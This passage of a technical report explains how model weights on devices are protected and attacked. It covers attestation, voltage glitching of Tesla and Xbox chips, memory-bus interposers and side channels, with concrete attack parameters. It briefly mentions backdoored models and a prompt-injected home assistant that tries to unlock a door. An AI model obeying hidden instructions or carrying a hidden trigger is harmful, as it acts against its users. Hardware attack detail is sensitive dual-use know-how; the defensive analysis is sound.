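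A TPM does much less, because it stores keys and signs measurements but doesn't run the model. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that publishes the TPM standard, gave an example for edge AI in October 2026. The company SecEdge encrypts an application and locks it to one device. A program in a secure enclave then verifies, decrypts and loads the application into working memory. Protecting the running model would depend on the enclave and the memory rather than on the TPM. The example comes from a promotional article that reports no attack tests.

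OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs, so anyone can read their circuits and start-up code. Google launched OpenTitan in 2019 with the non-profit company lowRISC and other partners. OpenTitan is a complete security processor that makers can use as a separate chip or build into a larger one. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a block for data-centre processors and accelerators that measures their firmware and signs reports about it. Open designs help researchers find mistakes, but a buyer can't tell from the published files whether the factory built the same circuit. The keys in the fuses still determine whose software the chip accepts.

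### One attestation exchange, step by step

Remote attestation uses the record from measured boot to show a remote party what software a device has loaded. Birkholz and colleagues list protecting an AI model on devices that a manufacturer has already sold, possibly from the customers themselves, as one use. In their terms, the device is the attester. A verifier judges its report, and a relying party acts on the result, here by releasing the key that decrypts the model's weights. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's signing key, and a reference value provider supplies the approved measurements. One company can fill several of these roles.

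Suppose a company sells a translation model for phones. A customer's phone has downloaded the encrypted weights but doesn't have the key.

1. The phone asks for the key. The verifier replies with a fresh random number, known as a nonce.
2. The phone's TEE creates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the secret one. It then signs a report that contains the nonce, the temporary public key, and measurements of the bootloader, the operating system and the program that will run the model.
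3. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with its approved list.
4. If everything matches, the company's server encrypts the weights key with the temporary public key and sends it to the phone.
5. The TEE decrypts the weights key and uses it to unlock the model.

The temporary keys are a common addition to the basic exchange in RFC 9334. Each element blocks a different false claim:

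| Element | False claim it blocks |
|---|---|
| Fresh nonce | An old report, recorded before someone altered the phone, describes its present state |
| Signature from a protected key | A program on a PC is a genuine phone |
| Manufacturer's endorsement | A key that the attacker made up belongs to a genuine phone |
| Measurement by the previous stage | An altered operating system is the original |
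| Approved list | Any accurately measured software is acceptable |
| Temporary public key in the signed report | The attacker's own key belongs to the TEE |

Paint's request for permission seems to lack such a signature, since Xusheng Li could reproduce the request with his own software. According to Android's source-code documentation, a single digest covers the signed descriptions of all the checked parts of the system, so the approved list can be fairly simple. A company can compare this digest with those of known good systems.

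An attacker could also pass the nonce to a second, unaltered phone and return that phone's genuine report. The German interior ministry's *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept*, a security plan for a digital identity wallet, lists such proxies among the threats to its attestation checks. If the server only approves or rejects the report, the altered phone gets approved. In the exchange above, the altered phone can't read the weights key, because the server encrypts it for the unaltered phone's TEE.

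The scheme fails if someone steals an attestation key, since they can then sign any report they like. Protecting the key starts in the factory. If the manufacturer generates keys outside the devices and copies them in, it has to guard every copy and the equipment that handles them. A device that generates its own key avoids this because the private key never leaves it, but the factory must still endorse only keys from genuine devices. Protection after manufacture varies widely. Birkholz and colleagues note that for a simple product such as a Bluetooth speaker, the only real isolation may be the sturdy housing.

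Attestation also reduces privacy, because a report shows which device and firmware someone uses. If the firmware is vulnerable, an attacker who sees the report can target its weaknesses. Some systems reduce this exposure by proving only that a device belongs to a large approved group.

### Releasing weights on a lease

Companies that place models on other people's machines can make attestation a condition of every release. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, published in September 2026, describes this approach for places such as factories, hospitals and shops. It requires separate evidence about the machine and about where the model and its accompanying files came from, because the machine or the model can be compromised even when the other is sound. The guidance is a design proposal, and Microsoft doesn't report any tests of how well it resists attack.

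A machine can change after it passes a check, so Microsoft treats each release as a renewable lease. The device keeps sending new evidence of its state, and the lease ends when that evidence no longer matches the approved state. For example, if a hospital's scanner came back from repair with different firmware, it would fail to renew its lease and lose access to its model until someone approved the change.

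Offline devices can't receive new rules or notices that the company has revoked their access. Microsoft recommends that these devices verify and enforce the rules locally. Risky operations should run only on hardware that can protect the model and provide acceptable evidence, and should otherwise wait.

If the lease lasts an hour, a short network failure could stop the scanner, but if it lasts a month, a compromised scanner could keep using the model for weeks. The device also needs a reliable way to tell when the lease has ended, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own. If the TEE relies on the operating system's clock, an owner who controls that system can set the clock back. A designer could instead limit the number of uses with a counter that nobody can reset, but a busy hospital might use up its allowance early.

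### What the anchor cannot show

A signature or a matching measurement shows that someone approved the software, but the software may still be harmful. A developer can sign a program with a serious flaw, and Oesch and colleagues warn that an officially released model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Every device would report such a model as approved. Oesch and colleagues see behavioural testing as the main way to find a backdoor, though testing cannot rule out a trigger that nobody tried.

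Even a well-made model can misbehave without any change to its files. A home assistant might read an email with hidden instructions and try to unlock the front door, while all its measurements remain correct. Microsoft therefore recommends a program outside the model that permits only certain actions, and independent approval for those with serious consequences. Attestation can show that this program is present, but not that every action it allows is safe.

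Attestation also doesn't prove that the measured model produced a particular answer. A nonce shows that the device signed its report recently, but the measurements in it may only describe the device as it was at start-up. Oesch and colleagues add that a correct model in storage may not be the one a later computation used, and that measurements of the main processor don't cover an attached accelerator. To link an answer to a model, the TEE would have to control the whole computation, including the accelerator, and sign the answer together with the hashes of the model and the input.

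Physical interference may leave no trace in the measurements. If a voltage glitch makes the boot ROM skip a signature check, a device with measured boot may still record the hash of the unapproved program, unless the attacker disrupts the recording too. But a glitch during a later calculation can change the result without changing any measured file. The Secure Enclave has circuits that stop its clock when the voltage or frequency leaves the safe range. A remote verifier, however, receives only the signed report, and a chip can still sign a correct-looking report after successful interference.

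## How can secure boot be broken on a device someone owns?

An owner can break secure boot through fault injection, which makes the chip miscalculate while it checks its software. The attacker disturbs the chip with a laser, electromagnetic radiation, an irregular clock signal or a brief drop in the supply voltage (a voltage glitch), hoping to cause a useful error. If this works, the chip fails to check the signature properly, or checks it and doesn't act on the result, although the mathematics behind the signature is unbroken.

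### How a voltage drop corrupts an instruction

Between ticks of a processor's clock, electrical signals pass through chains of transistors, and at each tick the chip stores whatever values have arrived. Its designers choose a clock speed that gives the slowest signal enough time to arrive. Transistors switch more slowly at lower voltages, so when a glitch lowers the voltage, some signals arrive late and the chip stores an old or incomplete value.

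The effect depends on what that value was for. If it was part of an instruction, the processor may execute a different instruction or skip one. If it was the result of comparing two numbers, the processor can treat different numbers as equal. In *Glitching a $20k Piece of History*, Lu (2019) describes using such mistakes to copy the boot code out of Sony's PlayStation Vita, a handheld games console. Christian Werling, who attacked Tesla's computers in the same way, is quoted in Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* as saying that the processor "has a hiccup, skips an instruction and accepts our manipulated code".

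Most voltage glitches fail. If the drop is too short, the chip runs normally, and if it is too long, the chip resets. A drop of the right length at the wrong moment usually crashes the device or corrupts something irrelevant. Attackers therefore use a small controller that starts the device, lowers the voltage after a chosen delay, checks whether the attack worked, and restarts the device if it didn't. A failed try rarely does damage, so the controller can repeat the cycle for hours.

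An attacker who can leave the glitching equipment running unattended can make up for a very low success rate with many tries. Suppose, as an invented example, that a glitch succeeds once in 100,000 tries and each try takes one second. The attacker then needs 100,000 seconds on average, or about 28 hours. The chance of success within that time is 63%, and reaching 95% takes about three and a half days.

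### Why one skipped check defeats all the later ones

The best target is the first check, when the boot ROM compares a hash of the public key in flash storage with the hash in the fuses. An attacker can replace that key with their own and add firmware signed with the matching secret key. The two hashes then differ, so the boot ROM should stop.

If a glitch makes the processor skip that comparison, it accepts the attacker's key as the maker's. Every later signature check can then work correctly and still approve the attacker's files, because the attacker signed them with that key. A glitch that only gets an altered operating system past its check is less useful, because the approved firmware still runs first and may have locked away secrets before the operating system starts.

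Measured boot and sealed keys can fall in the same way, because the attacker now supplies the program that measures the later ones.

A maker can't repair the read-only boot ROM on a device it has already sold. *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023) describes two similar programming mistakes from earlier work on the security processor inside AMD's chips. AMD used firmware updates to fix the one known in 2019, which was in the second program to run during boot. The one from 2020 was in the boot ROM, so AMD could fix it only in chips it had not yet manufactured.

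Voltage glitches are harder to deal with than either mistake, since the boot code may contain no error. A maker can write the code so that skipping one instruction doesn't defeat secure boot, or add circuits that detect glitches, but only in new chips. Updating the software that loads later doesn't help, because the attacker takes control before it loads.

### The Tesla computers

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin and an independent colleague broke into two computers in Tesla cars. The first was the infotainment computer, which runs the central screen and uses an AMD processor. In 2023, Werling and colleagues showed that a glitch during the boot ROM's check of AMD's key gave them root access, which is full control of the operating system.

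The team used the attack to switch on heated rear seats, which Tesla sold as a paid upgrade. They also extracted the credentials that identify the car to Tesla's servers and the keys to its encrypted personal data. Tesla had sealed both in a TPM, but this TPM ran as software on the AMD security processor the team had taken over.

The glitch lasts only until the infotainment computer restarts, and the team said Tesla was "relieved" about this. The attack unlocked the seat heaters because that setting needed no signature on the test car. Tesla told the team that it had required one since software release 2022.44, and a separate component called the gateway checks it. The researchers said they would need to do more work to test whether the attack could also unlock Full Self-Driving, Tesla's most advanced driver assistance, as Engadget's headline suggested.

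The second target was more important for AI because it runs the car's neural networks. It is the dedicated computer for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and has a chip that Tesla designed. The team presented its attack in Hamburg on 27 December 2023. The talk's abstract, *Back in the Driver's Seat* (Chaos Computer Club, 2023), reports that voltage glitching gave the team root access and let it extract arbitrary code, user data and the unique key that the computer uses to prove its identity to Tesla. One reason for the attack was that Tesla's protection also keeps outsiders from camera recordings that could help explain crashes.

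Notebookcheck's *Tesla’s Autopilot hacked by German students* reports that the tools cost 600 euros and that the attack used a voltage drop of 560 millivolts. According to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla’s autopilot mode*, the circuit board came from a local scrap dealer, so the attackers didn't need a car. They did need several years of experience with this kind of attack, which was harder to acquire than the equipment.

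### Tesla's newer Autopilot computer

In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues repeated the attack on the next generation, Hardware 4, which Tesla introduced in 2023. They took over the root of trust by replacing the first public key, as described above. They watched the traffic between the chip's security processor and its flash storage to see when the processor read the key, then briefly interrupted the processor's 0.75-volt power supply. They found how long the interruption had to last by trial and error.

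The attack succeeded 292 times in 60,083 tries, or about once in 206. At 33 tries a second, it succeeded every six seconds on average, and the test took about half an hour. The test covered only one chip, and another might respond differently. Even so, Hardware 4 would have to be thousands of times more resistant than the tested chip before an attacker had to wait overnight.

Kühnapfel and colleagues also show how a well-designed protection for weights can fail through one weak step. Tesla encrypts the weights that the car downloads. Its servers send the decryption key separately, in a form that only that car's computer can open. The computer decrypts the weights inside memory reserved for the neural accelerator, and the readable weights never leave it. But a safety processor on the chip handles the decryption key first and keeps a readable copy in its own working memory. The researchers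 list this key among the secrets an attacker can extract. Someone who has it can decrypt the downloaded file elsewhere, without reaching the accelerator's memory.

The chip's most basic keys seemed safe. Tesla keeps them in key slots, hardware stores that the encryption circuit can use but software can't read. The researchers recommend key slots wherever possible. An attacker with root access to a processor can read everything its software can, so keys are best protected when no software ever handles them.

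Tesla doesn't seem to have strengthened the design against glitches between the two generations. Kühnapfel and colleagues describe the attack on Hardware 4 as mostly the same, with "no new mitigations", although they had to remove more components from the board. Hardware 4 was already in cars by the time of the Hamburg talk, so its design is little evidence of how Tesla responded to the talk. At the time, the company had not publicly responded, according to *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*. The only change Tesla described to the team was a software requirement for a signature for the seat heaters. The researchers do expect outside analysis to become harder.

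### The console that lasted twelve years

Microsoft designed the Xbox One, released on 22 November 2013, on the assumption that its owner would attack it. Console makers have to stop people from playing copied games, so they need to enforce their rules on a device in the customer's home. According to 3mdeb's summary in *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), Tony Chen, one of the console's security designers, compared this to building a shelter in hostile territory while still letting people with a key enter easily.

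Hackers had broken the rival PlayStation 4's security by 2016, according to Kotaku. Chen's team had planned for physical attacks. As Chen explained in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), the Xbox One treats all data that it reads from flash storage, the hard disk or even working memory as untrusted. Each layer of software also has its own protection, and the keys change between versions, so breaking one version doesn't let an attacker decrypt the next. Microsoft could replace every layer except the security processor's boot ROM, as Markus Gaasedelen, the researcher who eventually broke it, notes in the abstract in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026).

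Microsoft therefore made the boot ROM very small and protected it heavily. It contains about 19 kilobytes of executable code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. Microsoft disabled the diagnostic outputs that would show an attacker how far the start-up had got. The fullest written account of Gaasedelen's talk comes from a small security blog, in The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, which describes three other defences:

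- The boot ROM pauses 37 times for random periods. About half of the roughly 300,000 instructions it executes do nothing but waste time, so an attacker can't hit a particular instruction just by counting from power-on.
- A memory protection unit divides the memory into 12 regions. If someone takes control of the code that reads the flash storage, that code still can't reach the rest of the security processor.
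- The code passes 13 checkpoints and keeps a running hash of its progress. If it skips a step, the console resets.

The impressive twelve-year record doesn't reflect only the design's strength. An earlier exploit, Collateral Damage, had gained partial control, though one of its developers wrote in *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, a forum thread started by crtasm, that it never reached the main system. Others in the thread thought few attackers had a strong reason to break into the console. Most of its games also ran on PCs, and Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a restricted developer mode.

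### How two glitches broke it

Gaasedelen began in early 2024 and had never glitched hardware before, according to the CyberSec Guru. He couldn't see what the processor was doing, so he measured small changes in its power use, a side channel. He also found that a voltage drop lasting 100 to 200 billionths of a second early in start-up could make the boot ROM skip the check that kept its diagnostic codes off. With the codes back on, he could follow the process step by step.

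The attacker needed two glitches in the same start-up, because the memory protection confined him to one region even after he took control of part of the boot ROM. The first glitch interrupts the loop that sets up the 12 regions, so the processor never turns the protection on. The second comes while the boot ROM copies the beginning of the next program from flash storage, where the owner can write anything. If the second glitch lands correctly, the processor jumps to an address the attacker chose, which leads to his own code.

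Gaasedelen took control of the chip before it reached the signature checks. Unlike the Berlin team, he therefore didn't need to make it accept a false key, and Microsoft's use of two kinds of signature made no difference.

Semiconductor Engineering gives each glitch a success rate of about 1%. If the two are independent, both succeed in about 1 try in 10,000. Finding the right timing first took millions of tries, and the CyberSec Guru reports that the constant restarts wore out several flash chips. Once Gaasedelen had the right settings, the attack usually worked within 1 to 30 minutes. That is consistent with the 1-in-10,000 estimate, since 10,000 tries in 15 minutes is about 11 a second, a third of the speed in the Tesla test.

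Gaasedelen gained complete control of the console. The security processor ran his code with its highest privileges before deriving the keys for the later stages. He read the fuses and decrypted the firmware, and could change any layer above, including the operating systems and the hypervisor that keeps them apart. Owners could use the same access to repair consoles with damaged storage, or to replace a disc drive that Microsoft had paired with the original circuit board. They could also run copied games, though he said this was not his aim. Microsoft can't fix the flaw with an update.

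The attack applies only to the original 2013 model. KitGuru reported that the later Xbox One S, Xbox One X and Xbox Series consoles are unaffected. According to the CyberSec Guru, this is because Microsoft had switched on circuits that detect sudden voltage drops by the end of 2014, and because later chips divide the work of the single security processor between two. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a Microsoft presentation, also mentions glitch protection in the Xbox One X.

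"Unaffected" means that this attack doesn't work on the later consoles. Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could also glitch the logic that reads the voltage monitors, but he has no plans to try. The later consoles may be much more secure, or perhaps no one has spent two years trying to break them.

### Faults without opening the case

Some attackers can cause faults without touching the hardware. Processors save energy by letting software adjust their speed and voltage. If malicious software selects a combination that the chip can't sustain, the processor makes errors, including inside areas that the software isn't allowed to read. Oesch and colleagues cite CLKSCREW (2017), which used these controls to break Arm's TrustZone, and Plundervolt (2020), which did the same to SGX, Intel's technology for isolated areas on PC processors. Both results apply to particular chips, and a maker may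 be able to block such attacks by restricting the controls. But they showed that a TEE can be vulnerable to faults caused by software that can't read its memory.

Starbleed (2020) is an attack on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a customer can define after manufacture, and it works without inducing a fault. Some designers use FPGAs to build a neural network directly in hardware. Many FPGAs load an encrypted file at start-up that describes their circuits. *The Unpatchable Silicon*, the paper that introduced Starbleed, describes a flaw in how two families of Xilinx chips handle this file. Using only the chip's normal configuration connection, an attacker can read the encrypted design and make the chip accept an altered one. The flaw is in the silicon, so it can't be patched. Oesch and colleagues stress that the result doesn't automatically extend to other FPGAs.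 The encryption wouldn't have covered weights that the chip loads separately from outside memory.

### The first device and the next ten thousand

The money and time behind an attack fall into two parts. Finding it is a one-off cost, and repeating it costs something for each further device. If finding an attack costs *F* and applying it costs *c* per device, then the average cost for *n* devices is:

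average cost = *F*/*n* + *c*

In an invented example, a team spends 200,000 euros on research, plus 50 euros on parts and labour for each device. The first device costs 200,050 euros, but the average over 10,000 devices is 70 euros.

The Xbox One attack was also harder to develop than it would be to repeat. Gaasedelen needed about two years, specialised measuring equipment and millions of restarts. According to the CyberSec Guru, repeating his work would take a cheap microcontroller, a few wires, a transistor switch and some soldering. TechSpot reported speculation that developers might build these parts into a modchip, a small add-on board that would glitch the console automatically.

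The one-off effort also falls when attackers can reuse earlier work. The Berlin team had studied AMD's security processor before it turned to Tesla, and its first Autopilot attack needed few changes for the next generation. AI is reducing the effort further. Gaasedelen used it extensively to write software copies of the boot ROM and the parts around it, so that he could simulate attacks. In October 2026, *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani) reported that Nintendo's current console had been jailbroken with help from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, but cautioned that it was "not a one-click hack". A maker that estimated in 2023 how long an attack would take may now have to shorten the estimate.

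The Tesla and Xbox attacks are both class breaks, because every device of the same design has the same boot ROM. A class break can still be laborious if it relies on a voltage glitch, which requires someone to open each device, whereas a software exploit may spread to a million devices with little extra work. The damage also depends on what the attacker takes from the first device.

| What the attacker gains on one device | What it means for other devices |
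|---|---|
| Altered start-up software | Nothing until someone repeats the attack on each of them |
| A key unique to that device | The attacker can impersonate only that device, until the maker revokes the key |
| A secret key that all the devices share | The attacker can use it against all of them |
| Decrypted firmware | It may reveal flaws that work remotely, until the maker repairs them |
| Model weights | Anyone with a copy can run them elsewhere and use them to design deceptive inputs for other devices |

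The maker's signing key isn't in the table because the device never contained it. Glitching a phone or car therefore doesn't let an attacker sign software that other people's devices will accept.

A feature lock can remain fairly effective after a class break, because each further owner still has to spend an evening repeating the glitch attack, and few drivers will take a soldering iron to their car for heated seats. A secret model is more vulnerable because one successful attacker can copy the weights and let everyone else download them.

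## What can be read from a running chip and its memory?

An attacker who can't get past secure boot can instead record the signals a device produces while it works. A phone has to decrypt a model before running it, then move the weights over wires and switch transistors according to their values. Someone with the right equipment can record the traffic between the processor and its memory, or measure the chip's power use and radio emissions. Secure boot and measured boot don't detect this because the approved software runs unchanged.

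### Recording memory traffic

A large model doesn't fit inside the processor, so its weights travel from separate memory chips over wires called the memory bus. A memory interposer is a device that sits on this bus and records or alters the traffic. If the memory isn't encrypted, the interposer records the weights exactly as the processor uses them.

Server processors from Intel and AMD can encrypt data on its way to memory. Their encryption is deterministic, so with a given key, the same value at the same address always looks the same. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting physical attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs), names this as a major root cause of the attacks researchers published in 2025.

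Suppose a program stores a yes-or-no answer at address 500, as a 1 or a 0. With the current key, a 0 at that address is always encrypted as 9F and a 1 as C2. An observer without the key who knows that the program writes 0 when it starts can work out that 9F means 0. When C2 appears later, the observer knows that the answer has changed to 1. The same two values would look different at address 501, so the observer's dictionary of encrypted values needs separate entries for each address. The dictionary stays valid until the key changes.

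A dictionary only works for data with few possible values. The encryption handles 16 bytes at a time, and 16 bytes of 8-bit weights can take 2<sup>128</sup> values, too many to list. Deterministic encryption therefore hides most weights reasonably well. It is much worse at hiding the small choices a program makes while using a secret key, and those choices can reveal the key.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, described the first attack of this kind on DDR5, the memory in current servers. An earlier study had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. The team built an interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that captures digital signals.

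The attacker must also control the server's operating system. Intel's protection requires at least eight memory modules, but the interposer could watch only one channel. The team worked out which addresses belong to which module, then changed the operating system so that the data they wanted passed through that channel. They also forced the processor to keep fetching this data from memory instead of its internal caches, where an interposer can't see it.

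Their target was a small Intel program whose key vouches for a machine's attestation keys. It signs with a method called ECDSA, which picks a new secret number *k* for every signature. If *z* is the hash of the message, *d* the secret key and *r* a public number that the signer calculates from *k*, the other half of the signature is:

*s* = (*z* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

The calculation uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed public limit. Everyone can see *z*, *r* and *s*, so anyone who learns *k* can solve for the key:

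*d* = (*s* × *k* − *z*) / *r*

To calculate *r* quickly, the program splits *k* into groups of bits and uses each group to choose an entry from a table. With groups of four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries. The attackers build a dictionary of the encrypted entries and watch which entry the program uses. Each match gives them one group, which is four bits of *k* in this example. One signature was enough to extract the Intel key.

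The team then used it to approve their own attestation keys and sign any reports they liked. The machines they attacked were fully updated, and the forged reports could come from a computer with no protection at all. In this case, attestation failed even though nobody had altered the measured software or broken the signature algorithm.

The attack also affected AI systems. Nvidia sells data-centre GPUs that have a protected mode and produce their own attestation reports, which services combine with the processor's. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer and presented it as if it came from their own. They then ran two applications outside any protected area, one of them a front end for a language model, and still passed Nvidia's attestation. A customer who relied on that check would have sent private prompts or secret weights to an unprotected machine.

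The interposer can also extract an application's own keys, so replacing the stolen attestation key wouldn't have solved the problem. The team demonstrated this on Secret, a blockchain network whose participants all hold the same master key inside their TEEs. Reading one participant's private key from memory gave them that master key. A model developer who used one decryption key for every customer's weights would take the same risk.

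A feature of AMD's newest server processors hides the encrypted memory from other software on the machine but not from a device on the bus, and the researchers extracted signing keys on those processors too.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and the makers' replies

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack that some of the same researchers had published a month earlier. WireTap worked on older DDR4 memory and extracted an attestation key from Intel's SGX. SecurityWeek describes a demonstration against Crust, a storage network, in which an attacker could use the stolen key to fake proof of storing other people's files. WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs.

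Battering RAM, from the autumn of 2025, changes the memory traffic instead of only recording it. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor doesn't protect. The parts cost less than 50 euros, and the attack worked on both Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory. According to KU Leuven, where most of the team works, the weakness is in the hardware design and can't easily be fixed.

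Neither company accepted that it had a flaw to fix. Intel repeats in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In a notice on the two earlier attacks, Intel (2025) adds that its memory encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection" against physical attackers and no protection against someone who alters or replays data. It notes that it had already described these limits in 2021.

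Intel and AMD are right that they never promised to stop such attacks, but their customers rely on the chips to do so. The companies assume that the server is in a guarded building and that its operator won't abuse physical access to it. Blockchain networks, however, often let anyone join with a machine at home. A company that sends secret weights to consumers' devices has a similar problem, because the consumers have physical access to the chips.

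### DDRop and the search for a fix

The makers had still not changed the hardware by September 2026, when *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a new attack on current servers. DDR5's redesigned commands make Battering RAM's address trick impractical, so DDRop instead makes memory discard a write and keeps the error message from reaching the processor. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook without dates or page numbers, whose reader can't tell that the newest line is missing.

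The missing guarantee is freshness, proof that memory holds the latest value written to it. On Intel's TDX, which isolates whole virtual machines on a shared server, the team prevented trusted firmware from clearing a new table of memory addresses, so the table kept contents the team had left there. The team could then overwrite the measurement that describes what a virtual machine started with, and a virtual machine containing a backdoor passed attestation as an approved one. Intel's stronger integrity mode, which the company recommends as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM, didn't prevent this forgery.

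| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Reported cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | Takes an attestation key from Intel's SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Under €50 | Reads protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | Takes Intel attestation keys and signing keys from AMD virtual machines |
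| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Discards writes | $159 in parts | Forges attestation on Intel's TDX |

The costs exclude the researchers' labour, and DDRop's price assumes a batch of ten. However, DDRop's designers published the circuit-board plans and firmware, so someone repeating the attack can reuse them. In both TEE.fail and DDRop, the attacker also controls the server's software.

A better form of encryption would stop the dictionary attacks. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026) describes one for neural-network chips that adds a version number to each piece of data:

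encrypted data = data ⊕ AES<sub>key</sub>(address ‖ version)

AES here turns the address and version into random-looking bits. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and applying it again with the same second string restores the first. The version changes with every write, so a 0 written twice to address 500 looks different each time, and the observer's dictionary is useless. If the chip also checks the versions, as Apple's Secure Enclave does, it can detect when someone substitutes an old value.

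Intel once sold something close to this in its consumer processors, a version of SGX that varied the encryption with every write. Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. It could protect 512 MB of memory, too little for even PrismML's compressed phone model. The server version that replaced it could protect up to 1 TB. Version numbers take up memory, and the processor often has to wait for the checks before it can use the data.

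Weights are easier to protect this way than most data, because a device loads them once and then only reads them. A single version number could cover a whole model until the next update. The intermediate results of a calculation change constantly and would still need their own version numbers.

Current processors can't gain this protection through an update. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing chips with new microcode, the low-level code inside a processor. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026 and suggests that organisations vouch for the machines they run. Intel has published a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. When the Ritual employee wrote about it in 2026, the tools for using it had not yet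 come out.

These proposals could work for a cloud company with guards and locked rooms, but they offer much less to a developer whose model runs on customers' phones. The most likely attacker there is the phone's owner, so a signed statement confirming who owns the phone would not show that the model is safe.

### What carries over to phones and PCs

De Meulemeester and colleagues tell owners of ordinary laptops and phones not to worry about DDRop, which attacks protected cloud servers. That is good advice if the threat is thieves or hackers, but it leaves open whether an owner could use an interposer to read a maker's model weights.

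People rarely need an interposer on a home computer, because administrator rights usually let them copy a running program's memory. An interposer is more useful on a locked phone, console or car.

Many consumer devices don't encrypt their main memory, and some that once did have lost the feature. Constantin (2026) reports in *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* that AMD disabled memory encryption on its consumer Ryzen processors through an unannounced firmware update, which Ben Kilpatrick, a Linux user, noticed in April 2026. The feature had protected owners by encrypting all working memory with a key that changed at every start, so stolen memory modules were unreadable. AMD could remove this protection because it controls the firmware updates. The chips still support memory encryption, but AMD now reserves it for its PRO line and hasn't explained why.

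Restoring the feature would do little to protect a developer's secrets, because the processor decrypts memory for any software with permission to read it, including the owner's administrator tools. *Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting weights on edge accelerators, adds that AMD's and Intel's full-memory encryption use a single key, so neither isolates one model from other programs. Both also slow down the small, scattered reads typical of an NPU. In phones and many laptops, the NPU shares its memory with the main processor, and the weights cross the same bus as other data.

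How the memory is attached matters at least as much. The server attacks used memory modules that slide into a socket, so an attacker can fit the interposer between module and socket in minutes. Many laptops have memory soldered to the board, and phones often stack it directly on the processor. To insert an interposer there, an attacker has to remove the memory intact and reconnect many very fine, high-speed contacts. The $159 price of DDRop is therefore a poor guide to the cost of doing the same to a phone. Soldering makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it, because someone with a good electronics workshop can still reach the signals.

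Flash storage is easier to reach. *Hello Again* (2026) describes an interposer for the small flash chip that holds a laptop's firmware and security state. The researchers found that Winbond chips can leak the key protecting the one-way counter that is meant to stop anyone from restoring an old state. They also found a flaw in how AMD systems use the counter that lets the attack work even if the flash chip has no weakness.

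Researchers built an interposer attack for the main board of a consumer machine, the Framework Laptop 13, and used it to guess PINs for Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system. The computer normally limits wrong guesses, but an attacker can get around the limit by restoring the state from before the guesses were made. Although the attack targeted the owner's PIN rather than an AI model, it shows that interposers work on consumer hardware when the bus is accessible, and that the kind of counter that could limit offline use of a model is a realistic target.

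Encryption also leaves memory addresses visible on many systems. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues used these addresses to follow what a protected program was doing (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). An observer sees only requests that the processor's caches can't answer, but for a model much larger than the caches, these would include most reads of the weights. The order and size of those reads could reveal how many layers the model has and, if it uses different weights for different prompts, something about what the user asked.

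### How power use and radio emissions reveal a weight

A chip leaks information even if no one can reach its memory bus. Its transistors draw a little current when they switch, and the number that switch depends on the data. The changing current also produces electromagnetic radiation, which a small coil above the chip can pick up. The current and the radiation are both side channels, or unintended sources of information about a computation. A recording of either during one run is called a trace.

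Suppose a chip multiplies known inputs by a secret weight, and its power use rises with the number of 1s in the binary result. An attacker wants to know whether the weight is 3 or 5.

| Input | Result if the weight is 3 | Number of 1s | Result if the weight is 5 | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 = 1001 | 2 | 15 = 1111 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 = 1111 | 4 | 25 = 11001 | 3 |
| 7 | 21 = 10101 | 3 | 35 = 100011 | 3 |

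If the measurements are low, high and medium, the weight is 3. A real attacker predicts the measurements for every possible value of the weight and calculates which prediction correlates best with the traces. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, and the attacker can test each weight separately, so a million weights require 256 million predictions, which is easy for a PC.

Real measurements are noisy because the rest of the chip is working at the same time. Averaging *N* traces reduces random noise by a factor of √*N*. If the noise is 100 times as large as the difference the attacker is looking for, averaging 10,000 traces makes the two equal, and averaging a million reduces the noise to a tenth of the difference. A lawful owner can collect a million traces by leaving the equipment running, and can choose every input.

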